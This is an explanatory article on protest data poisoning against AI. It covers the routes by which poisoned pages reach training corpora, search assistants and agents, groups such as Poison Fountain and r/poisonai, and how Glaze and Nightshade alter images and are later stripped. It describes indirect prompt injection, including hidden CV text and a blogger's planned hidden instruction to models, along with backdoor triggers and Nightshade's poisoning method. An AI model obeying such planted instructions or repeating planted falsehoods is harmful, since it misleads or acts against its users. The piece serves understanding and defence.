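# Poisoning web data as protest against AI, and the risks for AI agents

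## What is data poisoning, and how does a web page reach an AI system?

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer falsely stating that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and that Trump had caught it from Vance. Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai had made a running joke of Vance having rabies, hoping that AI systems would repeat it.

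Data poisoning means deliberately placing false, corrupted or manipulative material where an AI system will learn from it or read it. Machine-learning security researchers have mostly used the term more narrowly, to mean tampering with the examples a model learns from. The wider sense also covers the rabies answer, where no model had learned anything. Protest poisoning is data poisoning that people do openly, or with a declared cause, to resist AI companies or AI itself.

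A poisoned page can reach an AI system in three ways. A developer may train a model on it, a search assistant may fetch it to answer a question, or an AI agent may open it while doing a task. These routes differ a good deal in how quickly the poison takes effect, how long the damage lasts and who can repair it.

### Into the training data

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text and code, called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, collected by crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Many developers, including most of those who publish their data, instead start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages that adds a new crawl roughly every month.

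Suppose someone posts a false claim in the comments under a recipe. The crawler may never visit the page, because the site may block it or refuse it in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. If it does visit, Common Crawl stores the page as the server sent it, without running the page's scripts, so the copy lacks anything that appears only after a browser runs them. Reader comments usually get into the copy, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that automated advertisements cannot carry poison this way, because their wording is never stored.

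The stored page then enters a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that turns a raw crawl into a pretraining corpus. An extraction program reduces the page to plain text, removing menus and other boilerplate and sometimes the comments. A language filter drops pages in unwanted languages, and rule-based filters drop documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Many pipelines add a learned classifier that scores each document for quality, using resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value as a proxy. Another step removes near-duplicates, which makes pasting the same paragraph across the web less effective. Source code goes through a separate pipeline that checks its licence, syntax and structure.

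None of those steps checks whether a statement is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three protest tools through four public pipelines and concluded that the filters keep or drop documents based on format, regardless of content. The large AI companies keep their own pipelines private, and those may check more.

Graf and colleagues write the whole passage as a product of probabilities:

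P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

The first factor is the chance that an outsider can place text on a given page. The second is the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that it then passes the filters. Site owners control the first, whoever runs the crawler controls the second, and the model's developer controls the third, so the person posting the claim has no direct control over any of them and will probably never find out what happened. Because the factors multiply, a single one near zero is enough to defeat the attempt, as with the advertisements. For comments, the product was about 0.13 per cent, so any one comment is very unlikely to get through, but someone who posts by machine on hundreds of thousands of pages can expect some to get through.

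If the claim gets into the corpus, training shifts the model's numerical parameters very slightly toward it, as it does for every other passage. The model doesn't store the claim as a separate entry that an engineer could find and delete. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, a stage called instruction tuning, which can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, this effect was stronger in larger models.

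The claim has no effect until a developer builds a corpus from that crawl, trains a model on it and releases the model. The wait varies, but several months seems a safe minimum, and most pages will never affect a model. The effect can also outlast any one model, since the archived copy stays available for training later ones. Zhang and colleagues found one such page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset that developers can download. A crawler had captured it in early 2025 from a tarpit, software that answers crawlers with endless generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth.

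Neither the person who posted the comment nor the owner of the recipe site can undo this, because deleting the comment doesn't remove the archived copy. Only the developer can repair the model, and they have to notice the problem first. Graf and colleagues warn that a real repair may require retraining from scratch, although a developer might handle a single known falsehood with some further training or a filter on the model's answers.

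### Into a search answer

The second route involves no training. When a user asks a search assistant a question, the software runs one or more searches, picks a handful of pages and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations. Fetching documents at the time of answering is called retrieval, and planting material for an assistant to fetch is called retrieval poisoning.

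A poisoned page can influence a search answer much more easily than a pretrained model, because the answer draws on a handful of pages rather than billions. If nobody else has written about the question, the poisoned page may be the only source. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fictitious ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours after it appeared on the journalist's personal website. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the article through search rather than learning it in training, since no company crawls the web, filters the data, and trains and releases a model within a day.

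A false answer of this kind lasts as long as the assistant keeps finding and choosing the page. The author can delete the page, a forum's moderators can remove a post, other people can publish something better, or the company that runs the search can drop the source. In the rabies case, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that its assistant had been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the result. Dellinger notes that the language models behind the assistant came from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the three had to retrain a model for the fix to work. Such a fix can be narrow, though, because a differently worded question may bring the page back if it is still up.

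Both routes can also begin with the same crawl. OpenAI uses one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for search, OAI-SearchBot, and a site can allow or block each one separately in its robots.txt file. OpenAI's search systems take about 24 hours to register a change to that file. If a site allows both crawlers, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. A false page could then appear in search answers the next day and in a training set much later, and removing it from search answers would not by itself remove it from the training set.

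### Into an agent's task

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, as well as producing text. Coding agents work inside a programmer's files and command line. Others operate a web browser or a desktop through its buttons and forms. The user sets a goal, and the agent breaks it into steps, carries one out, reads the result and decides what to do next. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, such as web pages, emails and software documentation. This material goes into the same working text as the user's request, so a page the agent opens at one step can change what it does at the next.

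*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the move from producing content to taking action as a change in the kind of harm as well as the amount. In its examples, an agent may open files, retrieve credentials, execute code or move money before a human reviewer steps in.

The effect appears within seconds or minutes of the agent reading the page. The poisoned text usually stops mattering when the task ends, because it was only in the model's temporary working context. If the agent keeps a long-term memory or writes notes to itself, however, the text can come back in a later session. The results of the agent's actions also remain after the task ends. A user can stop the agent halfway, restore a deleted file from a backup and perhaps reverse a payment, but can't take back a password that has already gone to a stranger's server, only change it. Taking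 down the page protects later agents but doesn't undo what an earlier one did.

### What a poisoner may be trying to do

Four aims recur, and it is worth keeping them apart because evidence about one says little about the others.

- Broad degradation makes a model worse in general, with no trigger. A website feeds crawlers thousands of code samples with broken logic, hoping that future models will program badly.
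- A planted false belief is a specific claim that the poisoner wants AI systems to repeat. Comments on many unrelated websites assert that one make of car is more reliable than its rival.
- A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model answers normally until a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, and then produces gibberish.
- An instruction to an agent tries to redirect what the agent does. A shop's page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, directing shopping agents to choose the dearest model.

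Graf and colleagues use a coarser division, between attackers who want to reach users through the model and attackers whose target is the model itself. The finer division matters mostly because the amount of honest text that could offset the poison differs with the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to make a model generally worse at programming has to outweigh all the sound code in the corpus, and a developer's ordinary tests should reveal any decline. Someone planting a backdoor has very little to outweigh, since almost nobody else is writing about the trigger phrase, and a test that doesn't include the phrase won't reveal the problem. A false belief falls somewhere in between, depending on how much honest text exists on the subject. There is a great deal about Trump's health, for example, and none about the hot-dog rankings of journalists.

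Degradation and backdoors, as defined here, require the training route because both are changes to the model itself. A false belief can enter a system by any of the three routes. Instructions to agents mostly work when the agent reads them.

### Why false facts and hidden instructions are different problems

When a search assistant repeats a made-up report of a death, it has in one sense done its job, because it found a page on the subject and summarised it. The fault lies in the page, and a hurried human reader could have made the same mistake. It would help if the assistant judged sources better, by checking whether anyone else reports the event, who runs the site and how old the site is.

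Indirect prompt injection is a different problem, in which an AI system reads content containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. The surrounding content can be accurate. For example, some job applicants have put white text on the white background of a CV, asking the screening software to rate them highly. Every date and qualification on such a CV might be correct, but the software may treat the hidden line as an order when it should only be material to assess. This can happen because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched document as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

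A defence against injected commands can therefore be useless against false information, and vice versa. A system that never obeyed commands in web pages would still have reported the rabies deaths. Even excellent judgement about sources might not stop a system from obeying a command that a stranger had left in a comment on a reputable site. Limiting what an agent may do, for instance by requiring the user's approval for every purchase, reduces the harm from injected commands but does little for someone who asked a question and got a wrong answer.

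The distinction is somewhat less clear once a system can act. An agent may act on a false bank account number in a forged invoice, or a made-up installation step in a programming guide, even without a hidden command. Protest material that contains only wrong facts or wrong code can therefore still be harmful to agents.

### Protest, commerce, propaganda and crime

Protesters are a small share of the people who poison web data. They differ from the rest in their motive and, usually, in their openness about it. Poison Fountain, a project that supplies faulty training data for site owners to pass to crawlers, says on its public website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) quotes this line in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The individual samples carry no label, however, since labelled poison would be easy to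 filter out.

Sellers also conceal their campaigns. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, describes peptide companies spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, to steer what AI assistants recommend. Sellers need customers to keep trusting chatbots, unlike protesters, who may be glad if the public stops.

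States want to spread their version of events and seldom identify themselves as the source. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions, each based on a false narrative that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. One narrative blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. It is often hard to tell whether such stories are meant for chatbots or only for human readers. Criminals want money, data or access, and they have good reason to hide both their aim and their identity. Agents with access to accounts and passwords are their natural target.

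Protesters, sellers and governments can use almost entirely the same techniques. A crawler stores a forum post in the same way whether it contains a protester's joke, a seller's endorsement or a government's lie. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns run through networks of automated accounts, but the method doesn't require a government. When protesters publicise a tool or a weakness, anyone else can use it too. An engineer filtering a corpus can largely ignore the motive, but a court or a critic of the protest has to consider both the motive and who was likely to be hurt. In the case of a false search answer, that is the person who asked the question.

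## Who poisons web data in protest, and what do they want?

Artists were the first large group to poison data as a protest against generative AI. Website owners followed, angry at the crawlers overloading their servers, and by January 2026 an organised project was trying to damage AI in general. The older groups carried on after the newer ones appeared, and people with quite different aims now often use the same tool.

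### Artists

Image generators learned from pictures artists had posted online, usually without anyone asking them. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, summarize earlier research in which artists objected to models imitating their style, to the lack of consent and to losing work.

Image cloaking gave artists a way to respond without taking their portfolios offline. It changes an image in ways people barely notice so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. The two best-known programs, Glaze and Nightshade, came from researchers at the University of Chicago. Glaze, released in March 2023, is mainly defensive. Artists use it to stop models from copying their style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to damage the model itself. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Its developers said they wanted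 to make training on unlicensed images so costly that paying artists would become the better option.

A company could, at least in principle, meet demands for consent and payment. An artist who wants to be asked or paid has little reason to keep poisoning images once that happens.

### Site owners and their crawlers

Website owners have used robots.txt files since 1994 to ask crawlers to avoid parts of their sites. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it, and owners can't easily enforce it against crawlers that give false names. The system worked reasonably well while most crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors back to the sites they crawled.

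AI crawlers often send very few visitors to the sites they scrape. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of philanthropic donors, with about 1.5 million pages, reported that bots loaded 214 pages for every one that a human loaded. Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 35,000 pages for each visitor they referred, and Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day but never sent a visitor. On one day, the site received 3.6 million requests from Chinese bots. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) describes a smaller, independent gaming site that slowed badly as bots scraped its archives.

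These figures don't show that any particular crawler disobeyed robots.txt, since a crawler can follow the rules and still take more from a site than it gives back. Most angry owners don't turn to poison. PatronView's owner relies on firewall rules, and by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other people's websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

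Some site owners have given up on asking AI crawlers to stay away and on blocking them. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, describes feeling numb on learning that OpenAI had taken his writing without permission. He calls robots.txt a "social contract" that AI companies have deliberately broken, and worries that a long list of forbidden crawlers might show unscrupulous operators which sites have content worth taking. Blocking network addresses seemed like an endless task to him, so he chose "a Luddite approach", by which he means calculated protest against machines that devalue skilled work. He planned to hide a line in each blog post telling any model that read it to perform a long and pointless task.

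That is an indirect prompt injection, and it contains no false facts. Bailey hoped that if enough people did such things, companies might adopt "more ethical, opt-in based approaches". He also thought legislation would be necessary, called his effort "a drop in the bucket", and felt some guilt about the harm it might do to the environment.

Others set up crawler tarpits, mainly as a deterrent. One such program, Nepenthes, came out in January 2025 and drew a lot of press attention.

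### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain's organisers oppose machine intelligence itself, regardless of how companies obtain their data. Zhang and colleagues date the service to December 2025, and it became widely known in January 2026, when the technology news site The Register reported on it. Futurism, covering the story shortly afterwards, said the service had launched the week before.

The organisers are anonymous. One of them told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and that the situation with AI was "escalating in a way the public is not generally aware of". Nobody has publicly confirmed the employment claim. The size of the group is also uncertain, because Futurism mentions more than one member while Zhang and colleagues refer to a single developer.

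In their short statement of purpose, they begin by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, the British computer scientist whose work helped to found modern AI, that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". They give this threat as their reason for wanting to damage AI systems. Hinton has warned about the danger many times, but he has called for safety research and regulation, and nothing suggests that he is involved in the project.

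The organisers think regulation alone isn't enough because the technology has already spread around the world. "What's left is weapons," the insider told The Register, giving Poison Fountain as an example. The project is a web service that generates faulty text and code on request. Its website asks owners of other sites to "assist the war effort by caching and retransmitting this poisoned training data". Owners can take part by placing hidden links to the material or passing crawlers' requests on to the service. The project needs these volunteers because crawlers could avoid a single known address.

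It also set a target of serving crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. With less than a month of the year left, there appears to be no public traffic figure showing whether it has met this target, which is ambitious for text. If the average response were 10 kilobytes, a terabyte would mean 100 million responses a day, or about 28 times the number of requests that PatronView received from Chinese bots on the day its owner mentioned. Even a verified terabyte would measure only what the servers had sent, because a crawler's operator can discard what it downloads.

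Programmers argued over the project's aims in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on the forum Hacker News in January 2026. One commenter thought the project was meant to enforce payment by giving real data to companies that paid and poisoned data to those that stole it. Another replied that the website doesn't read like that at all, and simply presents AI as a threat to fight. The second reading fits the statement of purpose better, because the organisers offer no terms on which they would stop.

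Supporters in the same discussion mostly wanted to gain time or reduce trust in AI. One argued that the longer AI stays worse, the more time there is "for a real action". Another welcomed less reliable models because they wanted people to lose trust in the output as soon as possible. An opponent thought AI companies would carry on regardless and that poisoning would only make their models less stable and less safe. Someone else asked whether it was too late, and whether poisoning the web now would protect the companies that had already collected their data. In a joking response, someone implied that industry veterans with shares in those companies had a motive to do this. There is no evidence for the suspicion, but anonymity makes it hard to dispel.

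Site owners can use Poison Fountain without sharing its organisers' purpose. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the forum software Discourse, adds hidden links to poisoned pages and, by default, uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to open them. Crawlers that obey the file should never reach the poison. The plugin's developer says it targets scrapers "that do not play nice", so the poison is a penalty for ignoring robots.txt. Poison Fountain's organisers would presumably also welcome damage to models trained on data from crawlers that obey it.

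The project's subreddit, r/PoisonFountain, dates from February 2026 and mainly carries announcements and technical support. Zhang and colleagues studied its 306 threads up to mid-June. The developer had written 53.6 per cent of the posts with a known author and 22.9 per cent of the 3,182 comments, and had announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each version took effect immediately on every participating site, without the site owners having to do anything. It isn't clear that much would remain if the developer lost interest. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5 per cent of threads, and scepticism in 16.3 per cent.

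### The jokers of r/poisonai

The subreddit r/poisonai, a separate community with a similar name, is much larger. It started in January 2026. Tom's Guide reported 45,000 members in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Gray (2026) reported 46,000 followers in August 2026 in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, but called the subreddit "r/poison".

The forum describes itself as "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!", and its members write the poisoned text themselves. Besides the running joke about JD Vance's rabies, they have claimed that the US Food and Drug Administration ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. Members keep up the pretence in their replies. When AI models said that Vance was alive, members complained that the models were dismissing his death as satire.

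The forum's members want to ridicule AI. According to Tom's Guide, their purpose is to show how readily AI models present false material as fact. One success, such as the false report of Trump's death, is enough to show this publicly, so they don't need to corrupt a model permanently. They don't need any software either, which probably helps explain why the forum has grown so much larger than r/PoisonFountain.

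Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can easily expose the limits of AI systems this way, but finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of AI-generated "slop". The objection seems fair for r/poisonai, since making a chatbot give wrong answers about soup doesn't help artists get paid. It is weaker for someone like Bailey, who made a specific demand as part of his sabotage.

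Reddit's response to Gray addressed spam and coordinated fake behaviour in general. Its spokesperson cited a policy that forbids AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but it is unclear whether the policy covers jokes written by humans.

### Writers and publishers in 2026

In 2026, people who publish words and data began using methods that mostly artists and server administrators had used before. Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel and website that tests computer hardware, began hiding poisoned data in its performance charts to stop AI from taking its work for free. The source for this is *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, a short post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop in which a user summarizes an English-language video. According to the post, bots asked about frame rates now give biscuit recipes, but it doesn't specify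 which bots or how often, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

The motive for poisoning is easier to establish than its effect. Reviewers need time and equipment to produce test results, and if a chatbot repeats those results, readers may have no reason to visit the reviewer's site. In the most popular comment in the Wykop discussion, a user argued that corporations that steal on such a scale shouldn't be surprised when people start defending their work.

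SugarRhi~ (2026) passed on a similar appeal to writers and artists in October. The note, *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, offered tools to "protect your work and poison their training data at the same time", and readers reshared it 132 times. The list includes Nightshade and a font that is supposed to confuse text scrapers, but also AdNauseam and TrackMeNot, browser tools that feed false signals to advertisers and search engines. The last two are much older than the current conflict over AI and have no obvious effect on what a language model learns. For at least some protesters, then, poisoning training data continues an older habit of giving false information to companies that collect data without asking.

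Press accounts tend to treat all these people as one group. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a movement that wants to feed models bad material until they become less useful. That describes Poison Fountain well, but many Glaze users only want to stop models from copying their style, and wouldn't gain anything if ChatGPT became less useful.

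### How common is poisoning among AI's opponents?

Zhang and colleagues published the best count so far in November 2026. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 15 June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and the other four are large general forums such as r/ChatGPT.

The researchers searched the posts for text patterns matching 46 known tools and tactics, which produced 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify whether each candidate described an anti-AI action, what kind of action it was, and which stage of an AI system's development it targeted. This identified 3,312 actions. Human coders checked 378 of the candidates, and their labels for whether a candidate described an action closely matched the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where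 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

An "action" here is a post that proposes, shares, announces, asks about or seriously discusses an anti-AI measure. The count includes people who ask how Nightshade works, even if they never use it.

| Actions counted by Zhang and colleagues | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at crawling or training data, in the 21 communities devoted to the conflict | 936 of 1,678 | 55.8% |
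| Image cloaking, in the same communities | 564 of 1,678 | 33.6% |
| Data poisoning, in all 25 communities | 151 of 3,312 | 4.6% |

The 55.8 and 4.6 per cent figures have different denominators, so comparing them directly slightly understates poisoning's share of actions in the 21 devoted communities. About 125 of the 151 poisoning posts came from those communities, where they made up roughly 7.4 per cent of actions, which is still a small share. In the general forums, most actions concerned detecting AI-written text, often in schoolwork.

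The result also depends on whether Nightshade counts as data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues mostly class it as image cloaking because it works by altering pictures, although its purpose is to corrupt the models that train on them. Counting all 465 mentions of Nightshade as data poisoning would raise that category's share across the 25 communities to about 19 per cent at most. Under this classification, Poison Fountain accounts for 64 of the 70 mentions of named tools in the poisoning category. It existed for only about the last six months of the three and a half years covered, so a pooled figure could easily hide a recent rise.

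An error in the other direction means that the share of opposition aimed at crawlers and training data is probably lower than 55.8 per cent. After checking 2,000 random posts that their search had passed over, the researchers estimated that it caught essentially all the posts about image cloaking and tarpits, but only 9 per cent of those about opting out of training and 2 per cent of a miscellaneous group. Many of the missed posts name no tool, and they often concern measures that don't affect training data, such as putting pressure on AI users.

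Posts about these tools are also much more common than reports of using them. In the anti-AI communities, 58.8 per cent of the posts on cloaking, poisoning or tarpits only discussed the subject. Another 30.7 per cent urged people to use a tool, and 7.5 per cent gave instructions, almost all for image cloaking. Zhang and colleagues separately examined 465 whole threads about nine tools, including detectors such as GPTZero, and found 57 in which someone claimed to have used one. Many people may use a tool without announcing it on Reddit, as Nightshade's download figures suggest.

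Protesters often doubt the tools. Nearly half of the anti-AI threads announcing a new tool also contained scepticism about it. In the pro-AI communities, 14 posts criticised cloaking, poisoning or tarpits. Six of them questioned whether the tools work, and none objected to their use in principle.

Authors who had posted about an anti-AI action had lower odds of posting toxic content than other authors did (an odds ratio of 0.69), once the researchers adjusted for how much people posted and for their main community. Toxic here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people from a discussion. Before adjustment, 27.4 per cent of authors who had posted about an action had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4 per cent of all authors, but very active users have more chances to post both kinds of content.

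The sample leaves out r/poisonai, even though it has tens of thousands of members and poisoning is its whole purpose. Including it might not have changed the count much, because its members rarely need to name a tool, and a search for tool names would miss a post about soy lattes and bean soup. The 4.6 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many people are writing false stories for search assistants to find.

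## How do the protest tools work, and do the image tools succeed?

Members of r/poisonai write their false stories by hand, but most other protesters rely on software. Artists use programs that alter pictures, site owners use programs that generate text or code for crawlers, and some writers use fonts that garble the text a crawler saves. Researchers have tested the image programs much more thoroughly than the other tools, and most of the results since 2024 are discouraging for artists.

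### How Glaze and Nightshade alter a picture

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures and their captions. Its encoder converts each picture into a shorter set of numbers, called features, and the model learns from those. Two pictures can look identical to a person and still have quite different features, which makes image cloaking possible.

Glaze protects an artist against one kind of copying, in which someone fine-tunes a ready-made model (trains it a little further) on that artist's work. In 2023 this took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Before the artist posts a picture, Glaze chooses a different style and searches for a very small change to the pixels that moves the picture's features toward that style. For example, the Glaze Project says a realistic charcoal portrait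 might look unchanged to people but register with a model as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. A model fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style, so its imitations don't look like the artist's work.

The first results were very good. Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 people, mostly professional artists, and 93 per cent of artists rated the protection successful. Even when an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87 per cent thought it worked. But the researchers had fine-tuned the imitating models with their own setup, which later turned out to affect the results.

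Nightshade tries to damage the general model that everyone uses, so it has to compete with a huge number of honest pictures. Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Nightshade starts with ordinary photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs, and has an existing image generator produce some typical pictures of cats. For each dog photograph x and cat picture a, it then searches for a small change δ that solves

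minimise D(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to: visible size of δ < p

Here F is the encoder, D measures the distance between two sets of features, and p is a limit on how different the altered photograph may look to a person. The result still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, so a person or a filter that compares pictures with their captions is unlikely to reject it. But a model that trains on it learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

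### Why 100 pictures could be enough

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains how a few poisoned pictures can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions. Any single subject appears in very few of the training pictures, which the paper calls concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92 per cent of the nouns the researchers checked each appeared with less than 0.04 per cent of the images, or fewer than 240,000. To change what a model draws for one word, the poison only has to outweigh the pictures for that word and closely related words.

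Each Nightshade picture also has more influence on the model than an ordinary picture, because Nightshade's pictures all pull the model in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary in composition, quality and caption, so their effects partly cancel out.

In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested this on four models, including Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion. They counted an attack as successful when an automatic classifier didn't recognise the requested subject in the generated image. On Stable Diffusion XL, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned pictures of one subject, and 96 per cent with 200. According to the abstract, fewer than 100 are needed to control a single prompt. The damage also spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" had trouble with "puppy" and "husky". Further training on clean pictures weakened the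 effect only slowly. Another version of Stable Diffusion, poisoned with 500 pictures, still failed 84 per cent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

The researchers took the finished Stable Diffusion XL model and trained it further on 100,000 new images with the 100 poisoned pictures mixed in. The poison therefore made up about 0.1 per cent of the update, not of the original training data. Developers do update models in this way, but a developer who trains a new model from scratch uses far more clean pictures, which would dilute the poison.

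The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on a million images. The number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of unpoisoned pictures of the subject and related subjects, and averaged 2 per cent of that number. If the same ratio held for all 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic, corrupting "fantasy" would take about 5,600 poisoned pictures, and corrupting "portrait" would take almost 400,000. Users of a tool with hundreds of thousands of downloads could conceivably produce the smaller number, but many artists would have to poison the same word and steer it toward the same wrong subject.

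Shan and colleagues also damaged a whole model by poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each. By their measures, the model then performed worse than an image generator from 2017. The attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, so one picture in five was poisoned. Nobody appears to have publicly documented Nightshade damaging a commercial image generator outside the laboratory.

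### Removing the protection

An artist has to publish a cloaked picture before anyone tries to copy it. The copier can then take as long as they like to find a method that works, including one invented after the artist posted the picture. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, argue that this disadvantage is inherent in cloaking and that better tools can't remove it.

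The researchers tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures and generated images from ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's uncloaked work. They would prefer the image from the cloaked work about half the time if cloaking made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

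Glaze did poorly even when Hönig and colleagues did not try to remove it. People preferred the image generated from the cloaked work 30 per cent of the time, while Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10 per cent. The likely cause was a small difference in the fine-tuning software. Hönig and colleagues used a standard script that anyone could download, and artists cannot control which script a copier uses.

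The most effective way to remove the protection was to add random noise to the cloaked picture and then run it through an ordinary program for enlarging images. This brought the median to 40 per cent or slightly more for each of the three tools, so cloaking still left the copier at a small disadvantage. For most artists, that disadvantage disappeared when the copier tried four methods and kept the best image for each prompt, although the uncloaked work had only one attempt. Results varied a good deal between artists, and the tools gave them no way to find out how well protected they were.

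Paid online workers, not artists, compared the images because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might well notice faults that the workers missed, but an imitation that satisfies ordinary buyers could still reduce an artist's sales.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, designed to resist this attack. In a published note, they said it protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies quite a bit across styles and artists. The update can't protect pictures that artists have already posted, since copies of them may survive in archives and on other people's computers.

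In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues tested Glaze and also Nightshade, which Hönig and colleagues hadn't tested. Anyone can download the cloaking tools, so the researchers could make as many cloaked pictures as they wanted and train a detector on them. The detector identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. By comparison, two of the filters that Nightshade's developers tried in 2023 caught only 47 per cent of poisoned pictures while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean ones.

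LightShed can also remove the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed uses a network that ignores what a picture shows and reconstructs only the pattern a cloaking tool added. If the pattern contains enough information to pass a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as cloaked and subtracts the pattern from it. The method works because the patterns are more regular than the pictures they are added to.

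Detection alone is enough to counter Nightshade but not Glaze, the other Chicago tool. A company worried about Nightshade can discard every picture the detector flags. The poison then does no damage, but the artist's work also stays out of the model, which is what many artists wanted. Someone copying a particular artist needs that artist's pictures, so detecting Glaze is of little use unless they can also remove it.

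The most recent evidence suggests that removing image protections no longer requires special software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used short written prompts to ask ordinary image-editing models to clean up protected pictures. They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes, including watermarks and tools against deepfakes. They tested Mist as the tool for protecting artistic style, so their results don't directly cover Glaze or Nightshade.

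In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had a classifier guess the style of the images it produced. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for only 1.3 per cent of the images. The figure rose to 74.6 per cent when an editing model called FLUX cleaned the paintings first, and to 48.2 per cent when an earlier method designed specifically to remove such protection did so. Even with FLUX, the imitation was far from perfect, since Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1 per cent of the images.

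LightShed did worse in another test. Participants compared cat images from models trained on unprotected pictures with those from models trained on Mist-protected pictures that had been cleaned. When LightShed had done the cleaning, they preferred the unprotected version in more than 85 per cent of cases. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o had done it, they judged that more than 80 per cent of the resulting images fit the description of a cat better than the unprotected versions did. Only 21 people took part across two studies, and the test used cats rather than an artist's style. Still, LightShed's success in detecting Nightshade doesn't mean it can remove every kind of cloak.

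Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make a protection that would survive cleaning. They built the cleaning step into the process that creates the cloak for UnGANable, a tool against face manipulation, so that the cloak could adapt to cleaning. Only about three of 17 pictures stayed protected. Newer and larger editing models generally removed more of the protection, which is a problem for artists who expect their pictures to stay online for years.

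### Is it enough to raise the cost?

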